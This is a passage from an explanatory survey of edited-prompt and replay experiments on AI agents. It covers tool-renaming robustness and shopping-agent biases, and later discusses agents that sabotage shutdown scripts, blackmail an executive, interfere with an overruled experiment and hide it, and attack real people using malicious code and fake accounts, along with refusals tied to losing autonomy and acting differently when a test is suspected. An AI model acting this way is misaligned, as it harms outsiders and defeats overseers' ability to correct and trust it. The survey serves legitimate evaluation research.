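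Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn shortcuts when they must learn many tools from limited data, but the number of tools can't be the whole explanation. It is consistent with the difference between SciWorld, which has 26 names to learn, and AgentGym's WebShop, which has two. But AgentBench's WebShop also has only two, and the AgentLM models lost over 90% of their scores there. The training recordings and underlying models also differed between AgentGym and AgentBench.

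Small differences in these results may be due to chance, because the tables show only one score per condition and no repeat runs without the edits. Two of the AgentGym environments have only 20 tasks, so one task is worth 5 points.

### Offering both names at once

Renaming tests whether an agent can work without the original names. Gu and colleagues measured how strongly an agent prefers them by giving every tool two working names, the original and a synonym, and counting how often the agent used each.

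Let n₁ be the number of calls with original names in a task and n₂ the number with synonyms. The ratio n₁/n₂ is undefined if the agent never uses a synonym, so the researchers add a constant α, usually 1, to both counts. They then have to combine the ratios from different tasks. Suppose an agent makes one call in a short task, with a synonym, and 20 calls in a long task, all with original names. The ratios are 1/2 and 21, and their ordinary average is 10.75, which reflects almost nothing but the long task. Interface Reliance averages the logarithms instead and converts the result back:

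IR = exp[ (1/K) Σ log( (n₁ + α) / (n₂ + α) ) ],

where K is the number of tasks. Here it gives √(0.5 × 21) ≈ 3.2. Logarithms also treat the two names symmetrically. Ratios of 2 and 1/2 give an IR of 1, meaning no overall preference, while their ordinary average is 1.25.

An agent may also favour whichever name the prompt lists first, so the researchers ran every task twice, once with each order. Suppose the agent's real preference for original names is a ratio r, and listing a name first multiplies its share by b relative to the other. The two orders then give ratios of rb and r/b, and

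½ [log(rb) + log(r/b)] = log r,

so the effect of order cancels. With r = 2 and b = 3, the ratios are 6 and 2/3, and √(6 × 2/3) = 2. This is the calculation in the paper's appendix. The main text describes averaging the counts from the two runs before taking ratios, which does not generally cancel the effect exactly.

In AgentBench's ALFWorld, two AgentLM models had IRs of 15.5 and 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Qwen3-14B. A model's own IR before fine-tuning is a better baseline than 1. Gemma3-12B had an IR of 0.22 in SciWorld before training, meaning it preferred the synonyms, and this rose nineteenfold to 4.20 afterwards. Comparing 4.20 with 1 would understate the change.

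IR grows with the length of a run, so values from environments with short and long runs are not comparable. An agent that always uses original names scores 2 if it makes one call per task and 21 if it makes 20. An IR near 1 also does not show that an agent can do without the old names. The AgentLM models scored 1.00 and 0.93 in WebShop, where renaming had destroyed their performance. They may have had no preference while both names were available, but an agent that makes no valid calls also gets (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1.

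Developers can use both tests during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AgentBench recordings for eight passes through the data. On a database task, the model's score with original names rose early on while its score with new names fell and its IR increased. The score with new names recovered with more training, so a developer who watched only the original score could have stopped too early and kept a more fragile agent. In SciWorld, the gap between the two scores never closed.

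### Milder edits to general models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 general-purpose models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench requests about airline bookings. τ-bench has 50 such requests, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every unedited task five times. The researchers also tested the agents with five paraphrases of each task, with altered data formats, and with tool faults.

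Tool faults and format changes barely affected most models' scores, but the effect of paraphrasing varied widely between models. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little when the researchers reworded requests in the casual style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. On GAIA, the same kind of rewording markedly lowered several models' scores. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does little harm on τ-bench because the benchmark allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, while on GAIA it can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

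The high scores under faults are weaker evidence than the stated fault rate of 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail, and the probability of that is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

per call. In a run of ten calls, the chance of seeing even one failure is 1 − 0.979¹⁰, or about 19%. Most such runs would not have tested the agent's ability to recover at all.

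The format changes were also mild enough that any competent reader of the tool descriptions could handle them. In τ-bench, "reservation_id" became "reservationId", times changed from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock, and the program wrapped each response in an extra layer.

Some of the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, changed the task. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes the agent's first step. In another example, from a setting outside the main results, a customer's three checked bags become "a few bags", three in total, without the word "checked". Such errors can raise or lower a model's score. But the researchers generated the paraphrases once and reused them for every model, so the differences between models are more informative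 than any one model's drop.

### How consistent the agents were without edits

Agents often solved a task in some of the five unedited runs and failed it in others. Rabanser and colleagues measure this with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure equals 1 minus twice the rerun flip rate, 2p(1 − p). A consistency of 0.8 means that 10% of reruns would flip without any edit.

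With only five runs, the estimate is too high on average. If the true success rate is 0.5, five runs can never give exactly that rate, and the expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. Even so, the researchers found only modest consistency, including among the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models find more ways to solve a task.

The kinds of action the agents took varied less from run to run than the order of those actions, but this result follows partly from how the two measures are defined. Suppose two runs have n actions each and share m of them if we ignore order. Turning one sequence into the other takes at least n − m changes, so their normalised edit distance is at least 1 − m/n. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action frequencies is at most 1 − m/n. A similar argument covers runs of different lengths. An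 agent's consistency score for kinds of action therefore can't be lower than its score for order, however well it plans. The size of the gap could still be informative if compared with a baseline, such as the gap after shuffling each run's actions at random.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some agents' performance collapsed in PIPE's tests, while renaming parameters hardly mattered in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues. The two studies differ in both the agents and the edits. The agents that collapsed had trained on recordings from one interface, and PIPE gave their tools completely new names. Rabanser and colleagues tested general models and changed only how the names were written.

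The studies largely agree where they overlap. Most general models in PIPE had small or mixed changes in score, which is consistent with the Princeton results. The main reason for doubt is GPT-5-mini's failure in WebShop, which suggests that a general model can pass mild format tests and still fail when tool names are meaningless. GPT-5-mini, from 2025, is the newest model in PIPE, so finding out how common this failure is would require testing newer models with PIPE's symbols.

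The distinction matters most to a company that fine-tunes an agent on its own software. Its agent is more like the agents that failed in PIPE than those in the Princeton study, so good results for general models are little evidence that it will keep working after an update renames a command.

### Rewording problems without tools

Rewording problems can also expose instability in a model that reasons without tools. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems, each in its original form and seven variants. The variants paraphrased the problem, reordered its facts, lengthened or shortened it, set it in an academic or business context, or contrasted it with a different scenario.

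The researchers used another model to turn each answer and a reference solution into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. They counted an answer as stable if rewording changed this score by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was the most stable model, with 79.6% of its answers stable, and gpt-oss-20b was the least stable, with 27.0%.

This score is a poor substitute for checking the end state. An answer that copies the reference solution's wording but gets the final number wrong can score higher than a correct answer in different words. A model can also be stable and wrong. Each version was run only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changes are due to chance. The unchanged version was meant to measure this variation, but the stability rates don't subtract it.

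De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones from the same family, but their results clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5% of cases, far more than the smaller one, and its score changed less on average. In the Hermes family, the larger model was stable more often, but its score changed more on average.

The contrasting version lowered every model's average score by 0.09 to 0.45. The researchers describe this version as a stress test that does not strictly preserve meaning, so the drops show that extra scenarios can mislead a model but do not count as failures of an invariance test.

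### Rearranging a shop

Shopping is a useful setting for paired tests because the end state is the product in the basket, and a tester can change price, rating or position separately. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built ABxLab, a tool that edits web pages before an agent sees them. Agents compared two similar products in separate browser tabs and bought one. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", which they added to one product, the other or neither. They tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials.

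The table gives the change in a product's chance of selection, in percentage points, for five of the models and for 30 people who made 50 choices each. Most columns use the original product pairs. In the "ratings equal" column, the two products have the same rating.

| Buyer | Seen first | Higher rating | Cheaper | Cheaper, ratings equal | Added message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
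| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always bought the product it saw first. It therefore failed the invariance test on position and the directional tests on price and rating. Most other models chose by rating first and price second. When the ratings were equal, Llama 4 Maverick almost always chose the cheaper product. When the researchers edited the pages so that the prices matched too, models stopped favouring the product that had been cheaper. This confirms that the models had responded to price and not to some other feature of cheap products.

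Cherep and colleagues call the agents strongly biased, partly because people responded much less to the same features. But a buyer who always takes the better-rated of two similar products may be following a sensible rule, and no one has established how much weight a rating deserves. Several of the messages also carried real information, such as free shipping or a ban on returns. Position most clearly should not matter, but models usually showed the strongest position preferences when ratings and prices matched, which is when choosing by position does the user the least harm.

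The agents also responded to information about the user. When the instructions said that the user distrusted expert recommendations, such recommendations had almost no effect on six models the researchers tested.

### What a better position is worth

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, randomised everything at once. Their agents saw eight products in two rows of four, with random positions, labels, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. The researchers then fitted a model in which product j has an attractiveness Uⱼ, a sum of one term for each feature, and the agent chooses it with probability

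exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ), summed over all eight products.

For GPT-4.1, placing a product in the top row adds 1.045 to U, and placing it in the left column adds 1.122. The formula implies that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for each if it ignored position. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle of the top row, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer products on the right.

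The same model puts a price on position. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224, and multiplying the price by k subtracts 1.623 × log k. The two effects cancel when

k = exp(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1.

A product could therefore cost about twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and be equally likely to sell. The same is true for GPT-4.1, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the price could be only 17% higher. Measuring the effect in price is more useful than measuring how often choices change because it shows how much a user might lose.

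Allouah and colleagues also ran directional tests with only one right answer, in which seven listings were the same and the eighth was slightly better. When the eighth had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. When the eighth was slightly cheaper instead, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials. These are clear faults, since no reasonable preference favours the worse of two otherwise identical products. They were less common when the difference in price or rating was larger.

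The position effects persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list, although the favoured positions changed, so the effects were not a result of how the models process images. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. The preferences depend on the page layout and the model version. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top left of the grid, but in ABxLab's tabs it slightly favoured the second product when ratings matched. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

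## Changing stakes, oversight and apparent realism

A paired test can also help explain why an agent misbehaved. Suppose an agent sabotages its work after learning that a newer model will replace it. If the threat of replacement was the reason, sabotage should become rarer when the tester removes that threat. Similarly, if an agent attacks a company because it believes the company is part of an exercise, evidence that the company is real should stop the attack. These are directional tests, in which the tester changes a supposed motive or belief and compares how often the agent misbehaves.

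### Explanations as predictions

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do after an edit to the prompt. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and looks for unexpected behaviour. An investigator agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the names had misled it.

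The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between avoids many wrong labels, but not all. With 30 responses per version, an edit that truly lowers a rate from 65% to 35% will seem to change it by at most 15 points about 11% of the time.

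Karvonen and colleagues then gave an AI predictor three tools for reading a network's internal activations. None helped it judge the claims better than reading the transcript alone. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where this was true. For now, running the edited prompt finds causes better than inspecting the network with these tools. However, most of the prompts came from ordinary chats, and an agent's long run contains many more possible causes.

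### Refusing to shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. The models could find and change the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Some commentators took this as evidence of a drive for self-preservation, but that interpretation was disputed.

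Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not do both. When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if it left the task unfinished, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting. A model acting to preserve itself would have had the same reason to resist under either wording.

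Palisade's researchers replied that a model should not disable an off-switch it has been explicitly told to leave alone, whatever its reason. A later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), tested more models and prompts. Some models, including Grok 4, still sabotaged the shutdown script when told not to interfere, in one condition 97% of the time. The rate also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

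The effect of the clarification is good evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the original behaviour in the three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested. It doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on, which might affect behaviour only when the instructions are ambiguous. A tester could check for this preference by keeping the instructions fixed and changing what the script shuts down. If a model is just as likely to protect another program needed for the task as to protect itself, it is probably trying to finish the task. That would still be a safety problem, since an off-switch has to work even when an instruction is badly worded.

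### Threats, conflicting goals and objections

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments on an agent's motives. The researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

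The researchers varied two supposed motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Either alone could produce harmful behaviour in some models, while scenarios with neither produced almost none. These comparisons support the claim that the threat and the conflict mattered. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The 96% is a poor guide to how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals.

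*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for further failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment that would alter a model, and the project's leader has overruled the agent. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs. Open interference was common, though. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

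These rates come from a single scenario, which the researchers refined by searching for failures in a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The rates don't show which feature of the scenario caused Gemini's behavior. A tester could find out by deleting either the agent's earlier objections or the leader's decision to restrict its posting rights, and leaving everything else unchanged.

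### Four factors in a study of research sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body known as AISI, built this kind of variation into its tests from the start. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. Each scenario combined four factors:

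- the purpose of the research, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves or better at maths
- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user

The researchers found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but those that people checked were all false alarms. Because no condition produced sabotage, the results can't show which factors encourage it, and comparing refusals is more useful. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help, and their refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. For example, they refused far more often when the research would reduce a model's autonomy than when it would improve a model's maths. Whether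 the research would change the tested model itself made no difference to the overall refusal rate.

The pairs were not perfectly minimal, because another AI model played the user and invented the tools' responses as it went along. Its instructions were to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless task into a suspicious one. For instance, it changed a request about maths training into a request to make models solve pupils' homework for them. Souly and colleagues therefore reran the harmless tasks without those instructions. Refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

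In a follow-up on newer models, AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage, by either Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6 did.

### Replaying an attack by Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the Institute had to explain a real incident in its capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. The agents had internet access, and some used it against people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot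 Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have attacked only because it believed the maintainer was not real. If so, learning otherwise should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code.

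Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary. They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas", with neutral ones in every version. They then prepared 16 further edits, which fall into four groups:

- Some stated that the internet connection was live, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that its apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence.
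- Others stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.
- Others said that the attack would not lead to the flag, or pointed to permitted routes.
- The rest removed or reworded details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a simulation.

For each of ten models, the researchers ran 25 replays with no edits and 25 with each even number of edits from 2 to 16, or 225 replays per model. They chose the edits at random for each number. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. The researchers counted a replay as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

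With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in all 25 replays. With that many replays, the true rate of continuing could be as low as 86%, but the innocent explanation predicts a much larger fall.

The researchers then added a final section to the summary telling the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays, and Järviniemi and colleagues stress that ignoring even this instruction is a serious failure. The fall from 25 to 3 is also a check on the method, because it confirms that the model was reading the summary and that an edit could change its behaviour. One of the 16 edits had already stated that the maintainer was out of scope, but as one fact among many rather than as a prohibition in its own final section,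 and it was not effective.

With all 16 edits, the summary still listed the attack among the model's planned next steps, so Mythos 5 may have been following its notes without reconsidering them. If so, the failure was more carelessness than a settled willingness to harm people, though that would not excuse the attack.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked when given summaries for which they said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

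### Evidence, permission and momentum

In September 2026, Anthropic published similar experiments on separate incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Anthropic's researchers replayed five turns from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing it. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. This matches the Institute's result.

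When a blunter edit stated in a single line that the host was live and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. In the Institute's replays, equally plain statements had not stopped it. Timing may explain the difference, because Anthropic put its line in the latest output, before the model had committed to the plan, while the Institute put its edits in a long summary of an attack already under way.

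Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% if it had taken one turn since then, and 40% if it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A tester can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a model respects limits, depending on where they place the reminder.

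Replays of an incident with Claude Opus 4.7 separate two beliefs more clearly. The model had found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic made three edits to the record of the incident and measured how often the model took any action against the company.

| Edit | Acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
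| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It had acted as if it had permission, and it mostly stopped when an edit added a notice that contradicted this. Most of the actions it still took only read data.

The researchers also varied who the model was told would read its answers. When they asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers described as private notes that its operators would not see. This suggests that the ordinary answers understated its doubts. A model's account of its own beliefs therefore depends on its audience, so it isn't a neutral measure of what an edit has done.

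### Was the reasoning biased?

Both organisations think that Mythos 5 used motivated reasoning to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. It gave more of these bad arguments than any other model, and all of them supported that conclusion. It also reached the conclusion more often as the attack went on, although most of what it observed suggested the maintainer was real.

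The bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The maintainer was real, so a model needed bad arguments only to defend the false conclusion. A better test would add a case in which the maintainer is simulated and the model has an incentive to conclude otherwise. If the model then argued badly that the maintainer was real, a motive would be the likely cause. If it still concluded that everything was simulated, it might just be too quick to suspect simulations.

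Anthropic's evidence on this point is stronger because it compares how the model judged the same outputs in two settings. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the package incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions during the run. It could evidently recognise the signs, so something in the context of the run changed how it read them. The comparison doesn't identify the cause, which could be a wish to finish the task or an early mistake that the model never revisited.

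### Why newer models attacked less

The Institute also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a security exercise and an unrelated third party that the model could attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
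| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The low rates have different causes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly held back because they saw practical obstacles, so they might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

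XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree on why these newer models did better. Anthropic argued in September that the improvement probably came from changes to training. On a separate test, adding more training environments that teach aligned behaviour had reduced biased reasoning, and Opus 5 showed less of it late in training than early on.

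Järviniemi and colleagues think the newer models may instead have noticed that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. The Institute says its results can't separate the two explanations, and it does not claim that this one accounts for the whole improvement.

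For test awareness alone to explain the fall from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs, since 0.60 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01. This assumes that it is as ready to attack as Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, and never attacks when it suspects a test. Such a rate is possible if models often suspect tests without saying so, but it is very high. If better training also contributed to the fall, the rate could be much lower.

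Replays of the real incidents offer a partial check, because the recorded history has none of a simulator's mistakes. Anthropic had each model take one turn from the point where the original model was about to do harm. In the package incident, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 always. But when the replay was of an internal research model breaking into strangers' systems, Opus 5 almost always proceeded. Mythos 5.1 declined in about 75% of those replays, so its improvement is more consistent than Opus 5's. Newer models might still recognise these records as tests, and one turn of another model's run is a small sample of behaviour.

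### When an edit gives the test away

The same problem affects every experiment in this section. An edit to a motive may also change whether the model thinks it is in a test. Let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of runs in which it thinks so without and with the edit. Let a be its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test and b its rate when it doesn't. If the edit has no other effect, the rate of misconduct still changes by

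(w₁ − w₀)(a − b).

The 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* study suggests how much apparent realism could affect results. When its researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. If that conclusion caused the difference, an edit that led the model to conclude that it was in a test in an additional 20% of all runs would lower the blackmail rate by nearly 10 percentage points, even if the edit had no effect on the model's motives. But the researchers did not assign the conclusion, and a model inclined to behave well for other reasons might also be more inclined to conclude that it was in a test.

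Some edits do raise suspicion. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the Opus 4.5 preview was generally more suspicious when the research would change the model itself. This factor did not affect refusals, but the added suspicion could have cancelled out an effect of the higher stakes. Models also mentioned tests more often in safety research scenarios than in general ones, so greater suspicion might explain part of the difference in refusals.

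Suspicion can also increase misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish the belief that the surroundings are simulated from the belief that someone is testing the model's conduct. A model that thinks nobody real can get hurt may attack more freely, while one that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real network. Believing that the surroundings are simulated does not always lead to misconduct. In the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of 20 runs and concealed its sabotage in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. These samples are too small to show an effect in either direction.

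The minimum precaution is to measure how strongly the model suspects a test in both versions of a pair, by reading its reasoning and by questioning it in a separate branch. If the edit changes that suspicion, the tester can't attribute the whole change in behavior to the supposed motive. Comparing only the runs in which the model mentions no test doesn't solve this, because the edit may have changed which runs those are, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

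Better simulations remove some of the cues. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message format of a real coding assistant, and ran ordinary tasks through their simulator. Models then had to say which of two records came from a test rather than from the Institute's own everyday use of the assistant. The best model was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive. An agent given the same task in real use might become just as suspicious, in which case its behaviour in the test would still be informative.

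Agents also sometimes mistake real surroundings for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model calls its surroundings simulated, since Mythos 5 also called a real person simulated.
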